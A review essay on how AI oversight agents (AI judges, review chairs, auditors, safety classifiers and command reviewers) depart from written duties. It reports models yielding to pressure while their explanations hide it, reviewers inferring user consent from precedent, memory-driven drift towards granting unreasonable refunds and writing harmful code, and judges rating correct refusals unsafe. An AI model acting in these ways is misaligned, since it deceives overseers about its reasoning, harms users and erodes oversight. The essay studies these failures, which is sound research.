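Developers can teach an oversight agent its standard by training it on cases that people have judged. These judgements record what the raters did, which is not always what their guidelines said. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three people label court rulings written by AI systems. One annotator departed from the written guideline and marked 76 of 100 rulings as having corrected a lawyer's false statement. The researchers used the labels only to check their scoring, but a model trained on that annotator's labels would have learned the practised duty instead of the written one.

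Raters also differ too much for "human judgement" to be a single standard. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) took people's scores for pairs of chatbot answers on several criteria and counted one answer as the winner if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Winners based on a person's own scores contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The figure rose to 28.8% with the average of other raters' scores, and by a similar amount with a single other rater's scores.

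A model can also match people's judgements without learning their reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a predictor using only surface features of two answers, such as length, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a public test set. The voters may have had better reasons, since a careful answer is often longer, but a model trained on their votes could learn to favour length.

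A rule inferred from examples can be looser than the original rule. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an organisation publish only aggregate summaries, with personal identifiers removed. A rule extracted from training cases might only require redacting restricted fields. A hospital that published individual patients' records with the names blacked out could follow the extracted rule but break the original policy.

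Developers can instead train on the written policy itself. *STAR-1* (2025) uses a form of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the relevant safety policy before it answers. Reasoning seems to help somewhat with unfamiliar rules. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), safety filters that reasoned before deciding did 3% to 4% better on custom policies than those that did not.

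However, the reasoning may not be a reliable record of how the system decides. To produce training data for *ConsisGuard* (2026), a teacher model received the policy, a case and the correct decision, and wrote a rationale for that decision. The developers sensibly discarded rationales that were poorly grounded in the policy, but a filter trained this way might still learn to justify decisions it reaches by other means.

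### The RI-Bench test

Xie and colleagues built RI-Bench to test whether an AI agent carries out the duties of a senior role when it turns other people's material into a decision, ruling or report. The final answer alone can't show this, because a conference chair who weighs the reviews and one who counts the votes often reach the same decision. In an early version with real review scores split three to one, the researchers moved the well-argued reviews from the majority to the minority. The agents' decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 pairs. But the majority usually agreed with the real decision, so the agents might have been counting votes or judging the paper for themselves.

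The researchers wrote the material so that following the duty and taking the easier course would lead to different outputs. The main conference test used 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions. One agent acted as area chair. It read the paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended acceptance or rejection. Another agent acted as programme chair, read the recommendation and the same material, and made the final decision. Three generic reviews argued against the conference's real decision, and one detailed review argued for it. The agents' duty was to weigh the arguments, but siding with the three was easier.

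In the court test, an agent wrote rulings in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers had altered one side's argument to misstate a procedural fact, usually what the lower court had decided, while the case record stated it correctly. A judge should check the lawyers' claims against the record.

In the parliamentary test, an agent wrote the reports for 120 UK select-committee inquiries. Two witnesses in each inquiry had made a claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region. A committee chair who repeats the claim should pass on its limitations too.

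Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, played these roles under two prompts. The basic prompt gave only the role and the task. The other added five to seven duties, such as the programme chair's duty to override a recommendation that "merely tallies votes". Running every model on every case under both prompts produced 12,392 episodes.

| Role | Failure counted | Basic prompt | With list of duties |
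|---|---|---|---|
| Programme chair | Sided with the generic majority | 48% of decisions | 28% |
| Committee chair | Dropped both limitations from a cited claim | 47% of cited claims | 33% |
| Judge | Stated the planted error as fact | 3% of rulings | 3% |

Under the basic prompt, agents sided with the majority between 20% (Claude Opus 5) and 71% (GLM-5.3) of the time. These agents had no written instruction to weigh arguments, so the 48% shows how far their practice was from the duties of the real office. Only the results with the list of duties show how practice compared with instructions the agents had read.

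In the typical episode, the agents opened every file they had, unlike the permit supervisor, who skips part of her job when she signs from her desk. Whatever went wrong happened after they had read the material.

### What the list of duties changed

An agent can weigh the arguments properly and still agree with the majority, so the 28% does not measure disobedience. To allow for this, Xie and colleagues also showed the models the papers without any reviews. Under the basic prompt, the models then disagreed with the real decision on 31% of papers, so the generic reviews seem to have added 17 percentage points. With the list of duties, they disagreed on 34% of papers without reviews, compared with the 28% on which they sided with the majority when shown reviews. On average, the list therefore appears to have removed the majority's extra influence. GLM-5.3 was an exception, still siding with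 the majority 9 points more often than would be expected from its judgments of the papers alone.

It is also uncertain how often the lone reviewer deserved to win. In a small pilot, two machine-learning specialists checked the reviews of four papers. Both rated the lone reviewer's individual points as accurate more often than the majority's, but one thought the majority side was better grounded on all four papers, and the other thought so on three.

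The list's instructions to resist majorities also seem to have made some models resist good ones. In control cases, three detailed reviews supported the real decision and a single generic review opposed it, so a good chair would normally follow the majority. Agents did so 99% of the time under the basic prompt, but only 91% with the list. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 99% to 84%.

If the conference's real decisions were correct, the list would prevent about 20 errors in every 100 cases with a generic majority and add about 8 in every 100 with a well-argued majority. It would reduce errors overall only if more than about 28% of the cases had generic majorities. A principal who tests a duty list only on cases designed to catch failures could easily miss this.

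The programme chair added little protection. It agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 test cases under the basic prompt, and in 891 of 939 when its duties included overriding bad recommendations. Some agreement is natural because both agents had the same material, but the result resembles NASA's four-level review, where each level approved what the project groups sent up.

The judges did much better, stating the planted error as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). The true rate may be lower, because a majority of the human annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 such rulings in their sample. But the models may have known these Supreme Court cases from training, so the result doesn't prove that they checked the record. The list of duties did not reduce the errors, but it raised the share of rulings that openly corrected the lawyer from 9% to 25%.

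The parliamentary result is less certain because one annotator found that 14% of the cited claims in the sample had lost both limitations, while another found 85%. Xie and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare models and prompts. Among claims that agents cited under both prompts, losses fell from 46% to 33%, so the improvement does not come merely from agents citing different claims. The list required the chair to distinguish uncertainty from established findings but did not specifically require the report to repeat a witness's sample size. Some of the remaining losses may therefore reflect how the agents read the instruction.

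General ability did not predict these results well. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index but had the worst combined score under the basic prompt. The list's effect can also depend on the software a model uses to read files and produce its output. On a set of especially hard cases, the list raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.02 in one program and 0.26 in another.

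### Reversing a criterion and relaxing a policy

RI-Bench mostly changes the material the agent reviews. Another way to test whether an agent follows its rubric is to change the rubric and see whether the verdict changes with it. Two studies that did this reached results that look contradictory.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 health conversations in which the study's only judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had decided whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. They used another model to reverse the meaning of each criterion, then had Qwen judge the same answer again. Qwen reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those written by a LLaMA model.

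Most of the unchanged verdicts were "violates" both times, which happened in 82.4% of all the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the LLaMA cases. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". Bagaria and colleagues inspected the criteria to confirm that their meaning had been reversed, but this would not rule out such cases.

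The judge was also poor at noticing changes to the answer. It was given 493 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. It judged both answers as intended in 37.7% of pairs and got both the wrong way round in 17.8%. This suggests that the judge is weak in general and that its problem is not limited to ignoring rubrics.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges to be much more responsive to the written policy. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol each read records of AI agents' actions in 200 cases and decided whether the agents' conduct was safe under a written policy. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a more lenient one covering the same risks, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516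 changes were from unsafe to safe.

Some of these judges also changed their verdicts when Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same. The researchers also measured how often a judge changed its verdict when it read the same prompt again (up to 6.8% of the time) and subtracted that rate from the results. Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front still changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, and rearranging sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini's. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect beyond its usual variation.

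In one case, an agent correctly refused an obviously illegal request. The judge rated the refusal unsafe every time it read the original policy. It rated the same refusal safe after the policy's exceptions were moved, even though none of them applied.

In Weng and colleagues' figures, the smallest response to the lenient policy was about three times the largest response to rewording, so the figures don't really support their claim that judges respond to real changes and mere rewording with "comparable strength". Their evidence does show that rewording can change the verdict in some clear cases, which is still a problem if the verdict determines whether a company releases an AI agent.

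The most obvious explanation for the two studies' conflicting results is that they tested different judges. A small model may barely use its rubric, while larger commercial models use theirs imperfectly. The studies also changed the rubrics in different ways. A more lenient policy gives the judge a clear reason to change a verdict from unsafe to safe, but reversing a criterion may not change the verdict, because an answer can fail both versions.

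The studies also measured two separate abilities: steadiness when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and responsiveness when the meaning changes. A judge that always answers "violates" never changes its verdict when someone rewords the rubric, but it also misses every change in meaning. Chen and colleagues prove that neither ability limits the other, and they measured both in seven judges by editing scientific claims. When the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after edits that preserved the relevant meaning, they changed only 31.9% after edits that altered how far a claim went beyond its evidence. They were worse at noticing when a claim became more certain than when it was extended to more situations. The experiment edited the claims, not the rubrics, so it supports the distinction between the two abilities but does not explain either of the other results.

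Neither study gave the reversed health criteria to Weng and colleagues' judges, which would show how much the results depend on the choice of judge. A principal can run a similar test on its own agent. For example, the shop could raise its refund limit to £500 in a trial copy of the rubric and see whether the system starts passing refunds of £200.

The departures from instructions in RI-Bench and the two rubric studies are standing gaps rather than drift over time. RI-Bench's agents had no memory of earlier episodes, and the rubric studies compared one instruction with another, not the same agent's practice on two dates.

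### Ambiguity collapse

A system told to hold "suspicious" refunds might hold those of customers who have claimed before, when the shop's manager meant those with mismatched addresses. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call it ambiguity collapse when a model settles on one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the debate through which people would usually decide. The manager sees only whether the system held or passed a refund, and may not realise that there was a choice of readings.

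Their definition covers words with several meanings and words with fuzzy boundaries. "Harmful" could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a rubric can specify which it means. But even a rubric that specifies emotional harm will leave borderline cases. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that the law had banned for depicting "sex acts". The Bible contains passages that arguably qualify, and a yes or no from the model doesn't show how debatable the case is.

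Human supervisors also have to choose how to read a rule, like the prison guards who enforced a ban on "silent insolence". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models are different partly because one system can apply its reading to an enormous number of cases. People may also treat its confident answer as final, and there is often no identifiable official whose reasons they can challenge. The argument is conceptual, and the researchers do not measure how often this causes harm. They accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful.

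Ambiguity collapse does not always create a gap between written and practised duties, because a supervisor may choose any reading that a fair reader would accept. Pan and colleagues give the example of a rubric that lists criteria without assigning them weights. A judge uses it to compare two answers to a question about getting to campus. One lists two travel options and their costs, and the other briefly recommends one option. Either answer could win by 0.70 to 0.30, depending on the weights. A judge that chooses weights without stating them and then names a winner does not violate the rubric.

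Pan and colleagues then removed the discretion by giving six models the exact scores on five criteria and telling them to name no winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion. The models applied the rule perfectly when one answer was at least as good on every criterion, or when the answers were equal. But when the criteria conflicted, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 pairs, depending on the model. The researchers also swapped the order of the answers to rule out a preference for whichever came first. Whenever a model picked the same answer both times, that answer had won on more criteria. This is a real standing gap, because the models were following majority voting, which their instructions explicitly banned.

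Models that reasoned before answering almost eliminated the problem, breaking the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. But models can't use reasoning to find a weighting that the principal never chose. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged written answers under a rubric without weights, it failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Getting several models to agree would not solve this either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a group of models applied principles Anthropic wrote to guide its own AI systems and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement could have been more worrying, because it would have made one contestable reading look like the only correct one. A reading can also spread through training. If a developer uses the refund system's decisions as correct answers for its next model,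 that model may learn the same idea of "suspicious" without anyone at the shop approving it.

One remedy they describe is to apply several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, who can then clarify it. This makes good use of the judges' sensitivity to wording, but Weng and colleagues' results suggest that some of the cases it sends back will be clear ones. It will also miss cases where the model reads every paraphrase the same way but the principal would read the policy differently.

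## Whether AI oversight agents adopt norms from peers and superiors

New permit supervisors at the chemical plant learn the three-check routine from colleagues, and their manager's questions about late starts encourage them to keep to it. An AI oversight agent may also work among people and other AI systems that comment on its verdicts. RI-Bench's programme chairs often sided with a majority of reviewers, but those reviews were material for the chairs to assess, not advice from colleagues about how to do the job.

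An agent may give way to a colleague's objection without learning a norm. Suppose a shop employee tells the refund system it was wrong to hold a £60 refund. If the system releases that refund but holds the next one for £60, it has only yielded. If it saves a note of the objection and passes £60 refunds from then on, including in new sessions when nobody objects, its practised duty has changed. The studies of AI systems in supervisory roles are mostly about yielding, while the studies of lasting norms used other kinds of agents.

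### An AI auditor under pressure

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) gave AI models the role of a senior associate at an audit firm, working under a partner. The models estimated how much the firm's client, an invented manufacturer, should set aside for unpaid bills, obsolete stock or warranty claims. This setup comes close to testing an AI oversight agent under pressure from its colleagues and superiors.

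Each of these three accounts had two cases, one with a large discrepancy and one with a small one. In all six, the client's management had recorded less than the audit team expected. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for customers who would not pay, while the team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. Wang used twelve combinations of model and amount of reasoning, with models from the GPT-6, Claude, Gemma and Qwen families.

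The models first made their own estimates. When they saw only management's explanation, they stayed at or near the audit team's figure. When they also saw three supporting documents, most moved 20% to 70% of the way towards management's figure, so they did respond to evidence.

Each model then received a message that someone had reviewed its estimate and considered it too high or too low. The message said no further information was available and asked the model to reconsider. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a senior associate from another firm conducting a quality review, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). A neutral message, which only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate, showed how much estimates changed without a challenge.

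The table gives the average change for seven of the settings, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. Each cell gives the response to "too high" first, then the response to "too low". Negative numbers mean a move towards management's figure.

| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
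| GPT-6 Luna | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

In the unpaid bills case, the gap was $1.1 million, so a change of −20 would lower the estimate by $220,000. The partner moved estimates significantly more than the neutral message did in nine of the twelve settings. The fellow associate did so in seven, but only three of those seven results remain significant after correcting for the twelve tests. An average can also hide rare but large changes. Astra's +8 came from three of 36 trials, in which its estimate moved by about the whole gap.

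The GPT-6 models and Opus yielded almost entirely in the cautious direction, usually returning to about the audit team's figure. The GPT-6 models had started near that figure unless they had seen the supporting documents, so much of their movement probably came from withdrawing a concession they had based on evidence. This caution can make the estimate worse, but Wang's cases have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show how often it did.

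The client had much less influence. When the CFO called an estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it, but Haiku did in about a third of trials and the Qwen settings in about a quarter. The outside reviewer moved estimates about as much as the fellow associate did. Wang concludes that the models responded to whether a person had a stake in the outcome, rather than whether they were an insider. This is plausible, but the outside reviewer also had an official role in checking the audit, which may have given the objection more weight.

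Whether yielding was wrong depends on who objected. Under auditing standards, a client's unsupported opinion is not evidence and should not change the estimate. A partner's comment is not evidence about unpaid bills either, but it is a good reason to recheck the estimate because the partner is responsible for reviewing the associate's work. The models' prompt contained no rule about challenges, so yielding did not violate a written instruction.

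A principal would find it hard to detect this yielding from the written explanations. Models that changed their estimates usually recalculated them from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the challenger, so someone who read only the final file would take the new figure for the model's own judgement. Wang recommends recording every challenge, and also proposes instructing the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but has not tested this instruction.

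### Hints about promotion and jobs

In some messages, the partner added that promotions were coming up and that the associate was the front runner. In others, the CFO mentioned that the client would be recruiting and was impressed with the associate's work. For comparison, other messages included an irrelevant remark of similar length, such as a note that a team meeting had moved to Thursday.

The hints made the models less willing to revise. Across the twelve settings, their estimates moved an average of 5.8 percentage points less in the direction the challenger wanted than after an irrelevant remark. The share of responses that escalated the matter to a manager or partner rose by 41 points, and the share that mentioned a threat to independence rose by 59 points. Wang identified these mentions by keywords.

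The effect on the estimates is less certain than the effect on escalation, because both hints praised the associate's work, and praise alone may make a model stick to its answer. An early version of the irrelevant remark, which said that the partner had found the working papers in good order, also reduced yielding. Compared with that version, the hints reduced yielding significantly in only four settings.

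Opus described the client's job hint as a threat every time but never the promotion hint. The auditing profession's code of ethics makes much the same distinction, listing employment with a client as a threat but not promotion within the firm. The models may therefore have been applying a written rule learned in training. They also had no career to advance, so their resistance to these hints is weak evidence of how they would respond to something that does shape their behaviour, such as a reward during training.

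### The comparison with human auditors

Lord and DeZoort (2001) tested how social pressure affects human auditors. According to Wang, pressure from a superior made the auditors more willing to sign off a materially misstated balance, while pressure from peers made no significant difference. The AI models seem more open to peer influence than the human auditors, since the fellow associate changed at least some estimates in eleven of the twelve settings.

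However, the two experiments applied different kinds of peer pressure. DeZoort and Lord distinguish conformity pressure, which comes from what people believe their peers' norms to be, from compliance pressure, which comes from an explicit request. The human auditors faced conformity pressure, which is closer to a working norm. The AI models faced a colleague who disagreed and asked them to reconsider, so Wang's experiment does not show what they would do if they merely noticed that other auditors were more lenient.

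It would be premature to conclude that AI auditors are more easily led by peers than human auditors are. No human auditors worked on Wang's cases, and the classic experiments pushed auditors only towards leniency, so those experiments could not have detected whether pressure can also make auditors more cautious. Other evidence suggests that peers do influence people in supervisory jobs. Wang cites a recent study by Black and colleagues in which a situation designed to increase conformity pressure made senior audit reviewers more cautious. Some of the police studies found that colleagues had effects that lasted for years.

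Human and AI auditors differ more in how they respond to clients. Earlier experiments found that human auditors tend to concede something to a client, up to a point. Most of the AI models conceded nothing, but the CFO in Wang's study offered no arguments, and a real one would. Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, an AI auditor has no fee to lose, but the firm that chooses and configures it does.

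### Showing an AI judge what others said

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested AI models as judges, so it does concern AI oversight agents. In each trial, an AI agent answered a factual question, read answers attributed to six invented people, and answered again. A judge rated the truthfulness of the final answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six answers and once after seeing them. The agent's answer was the same both times, so any systematic difference in the ratings came from the judge.

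The researchers used 1,500 questions from three public test sets. Four small open models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) both answered questions and judged answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The six people influenced the answering agents. On TruthfulQA, a classifier estimated how strongly each final answer endorsed a particular false claim. Average endorsement was 14% without the six people, 9% when all six were right and 33% when all six made the false claim. Apparent seniority also mattered. When all six made the false claim, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the average from 26% to 40%.

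The judges also changed their ratings, but in different directions. Guerra and colleagues report each judge's change as a coefficient in a statistical model of its ratings. For Mistral on TruthfulQA, the coefficient was +0.637. If Mistral had a 50% chance of rating an answer 4 or 5 without seeing the six people's responses, this coefficient implies a chance of about 65% when all six were right and 35% when all six were wrong. For Gemma, the coefficient was −0.327, which implies that the same 50% chance would become about 42% when all six were right and 58% when all six were wrong.

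Llama (−0.237), GPT-5.4-mini (−0.172) and GPT-4o (−0.096) moved in the same direction as Gemma, but the researchers estimated the shifts for the two GPT models separately, so the sizes of those shifts are not directly comparable. Qwen hardly changed on TruthfulQA but moved in Mistral's direction on the other two test sets.

The coefficients do not show whether Mistral followed the group or whether Gemma resisted it, because the statistical model does not account for whether the answer agreed with the six people. When Gemma rated answers more highly after seeing six false claims, it may have favoured a correct answer by contrast with them, or it may have become more lenient towards an answer that repeated the false claim. The statistical model would also not detect a judge that marked every answer down by the same amount whenever a discussion was visible.

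A judge that does not know the answer might reasonably treat other people's views as evidence, and these judges often did not know it. Without an answer key, the four open models gave a 4 or 5 to answers known to be correct only 73% of the time, compared with 98% when they had the key. A stronger judge might rely less on the six opinions.

The six people were also peers of the agent being judged, not of the judge. They were like other welders at the chemical plant telling the permit supervisor what they think of a crew's work. The study therefore shows that comments from a supervised agent's peers can affect an AI judge's verdict, but not that the judge adopts the standards of other judges. As a precaution, a principal can have the judge rate an answer before seeing the surrounding discussion, then show it the discussion and record whether the rating changes.

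### Learning an unwritten rule

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can learn a norm well enough to use it later. The agents were newcomers to a small simulated community, such as a café or a library, and did not supervise anyone. They moved around a grid and had to complete tasks such as ordering at a counter and then leaving.

Each community had a hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag, moving only on even-numbered turns, or leaving by the left-hand door. The researchers chose 50 arbitrary rules so that models could not rely on manners they already knew. If an agent broke a rule, a red X appeared on it for everyone to see. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the rule while pursuing its own tasks. It then had to act on its final belief in new situations, without further learning. This belief resembles a note that an AI oversight agent might carry from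 one session to the next.

Claude Opus 5 finished the tasks without breaking the rule in 55.3% of tests in the same layout and 51.3% in new layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0% in the same layout and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while four smaller models scored 3.3% or less. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it. Human participants reached 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 rules, so a typical person would have done worse.

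The agents' beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over 56 steps, it saw others make 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without getting a red X, but it revised its belief only after it was penalized itself.

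Limited memory may be part of the explanation. The agents kept a permanent record of the violations they had seen, but otherwise could look back only ten steps. Remembering other agents' ordinary behaviour might have helped. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol saw about three contradictory moves per step, so its last ten steps would usually have included around 30.

If AI oversight agents learn in the same way, they may be slow to pick up a lax routine just by watching colleagues. Unlike the new permit supervisor, an AI reviewer might keep making all five checks until someone complained. This would protect the principal against some bad habits but also make good unwritten practices harder to learn. This is speculative because Li and colleagues did not ask any agent to supervise, and their penalties were much clearer than the usual signs of a colleague's annoyance.

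Training a small model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions helped only a little. Its score on rules it had not seen in training rose from 0% to 13.7%, and its beliefs still hardly changed in response to what other agents did.

### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that groups of language models can settle on shared conventions without a central authority. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes the naming game they used. In each round, two randomly chosen agents independently pick a word from a short list. They get a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. After enough rounds the whole group uses the same word, which can be one that its members would be unlikely to choose individually.

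Agreeing on a name is much easier than working out a hidden rule in NormGym, which may explain why agents there learned so little from one another. Any word will do as long as the others use it, and an agent can see from its partner's choice which word would have matched. In NormGym, a single permitted move rules out very few possibilities. If the newcomer sees someone leave by the left-hand door without penalty, it can conclude that this door is allowed, but it still can't tell whether the hidden rule concerns the other doors, the queue or the seats.

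The naming game also rewards or penalises each agent for its own choices, the kind of feedback NormGym's agents used best. The results are compatible if language models adjust readily to the consequences of their own actions but are poor at inferring rules from what other agents do.

The naming result is most relevant to AI oversight agents when two systems have to agree. Suppose the shop uses one system to label refunds as suspicious and another to confirm the labels, and every disagreement goes to a manager who dislikes being interrupted. If both systems can remember earlier cases, they might settle on a shared meaning for "suspicious" that neither would have chosen alone and that the manager never approved. The naming game involved no supervision, so this remains untested.

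### Shared behaviour and shared expectations

Even if the two refund systems did converge, that alone would not show that they had a working norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that agents can behave alike because they imitate each other, because each finds it advantageous, or because they share expectations. Following earlier work on human norms, the paper distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what one ought to do, and a norm requires both.

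The researchers had small language models play a public goods game in groups of four, again without any supervision. In each of 20 rounds, each agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put in a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. A contributed token was therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but returned only 0.4 to the agent who gave it, so each agent had a reason to let the others contribute.

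In some versions, the researchers also asked each agent privately what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. The agents' answers became more alike over the 20 rounds, but they agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. Agents tended to move their next contribution towards their own stated expectations, although GPT-4o-mini's belief about what was acceptable had no significant effect.

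Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose standard for an acceptable contribution was half as high. When they did this after 20 rounds, the difference between the newcomers and the others had almost disappeared five rounds later. Unlike NormGym's newcomers, these agents could see a number to copy, so their adjustment is not evidence that they inferred an unwritten rule.

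Asking the agents about their expectations may have helped to create those expectations. Each agent saw its earlier answers before deciding what to contribute next, and the questions alone raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens, depending on the model. The answers were also self-reports, which may not reflect what determined the agents' behaviour.

The argument is particularly useful for AI oversight agents because many of them may be copies of the same model. If ten copies all approve refunds without an order number when the customer sounds upset, the most likely explanation is their shared training, which could make them behave identically without exchanging messages.

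The shop could test for a working norm by adding an eleventh system that holds those refunds, then seeing whether the other ten object or the newcomer changes its practice. It could then clear the newcomer's session, keep any notes it had saved, and test it alone on new cases. If the newcomer held such refunds at first but still passed them in this test, it would have learned something from the others that outlasted the conversation.

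## Whether experience changes an AI oversight agent's standard

The permit supervisor's standard can slip without influence from colleagues, because every skipped visit that ends well makes the next one easier to skip. An AI oversight agent's standard might change in a similar way, but only if the agent carries something from earlier cases into later ones. In the largest direct comparison between people and an AI reviewer, the AI carries very little from one case to the next.

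### People and an automated reviewer

Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on its user's computer. By default, users used to have to approve these commands. In "auto mode", a second AI system reviews them instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this reviewer with people.

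Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%). The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and let through 6 that testers had blocked.

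Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%. The reviewer's rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. If the purpose of a permission request is to let somebody stop a dangerous command, most of the testers' failure was present from the start, because even early on they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

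Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a separate study of people who review code written by AI agents, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. The reviewers may have learned that the code was usually good, but they also put less effort into their comments, which the study interprets as a sign of habit. However, 35% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 points became stricter.

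Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the automated reviewer that read the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions or the agent's explanations, which might have persuaded it to make a bad decision. Its instructions were a fixed template with slots for the systems a user trusts, the actions to block and any exceptions. The description mentions no memory between sessions. A reviewer built this way starts each session with the same instructions and no memory of earlier ones, so it has little opportunity to drift. Its steady performance is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer that keeps notes would also stay steady.

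Events within a session could still mislead the reviewer. Anthropic tested the earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as a precedent permitting the new one.

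The experiment has some limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers had little to lose because they were working on someone else's code in a low-stakes environment, and a developer protecting her own database might look more carefully. The 89% measures only the share of dangerous commands the reviewer stopped, not how many harmless ones it blocked. The earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

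### Agents that keep a memory

The main experiments on how stored memory changes an AI agent's behaviour tested agents that do tasks such as programming and customer service, rather than agents that oversee others. They can show that stored experience can change a model's standard, but not how much it would change an overseer's.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from an agent's attempts to improve itself. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary, harmless software repairs three times and saved notes on the strategies it learned. With these notes, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

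Another experiment is closer to the online shop's refund system. Researchers ran a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B through 100 rounds of simulated conversations and gave it the same ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

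This was one agent with ten test requests, so it is weak evidence of how often such a change happens. But it suggests that drift in an AI agent can happen quickly. A shop that checked its system at round 50 would have had no warning. The same researchers found that when models trained themselves on problems they had generated, their scores on a safety test fell more gradually, over 200 training steps.

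Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. With these histories in memory, leading models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 often chose whatever had worked before, even when it harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. None of the models behaved unsafely without the histories. The researchers supplied the histories, so these cases show that models will follow a misleading record but don't show whether they would build one up themselves.

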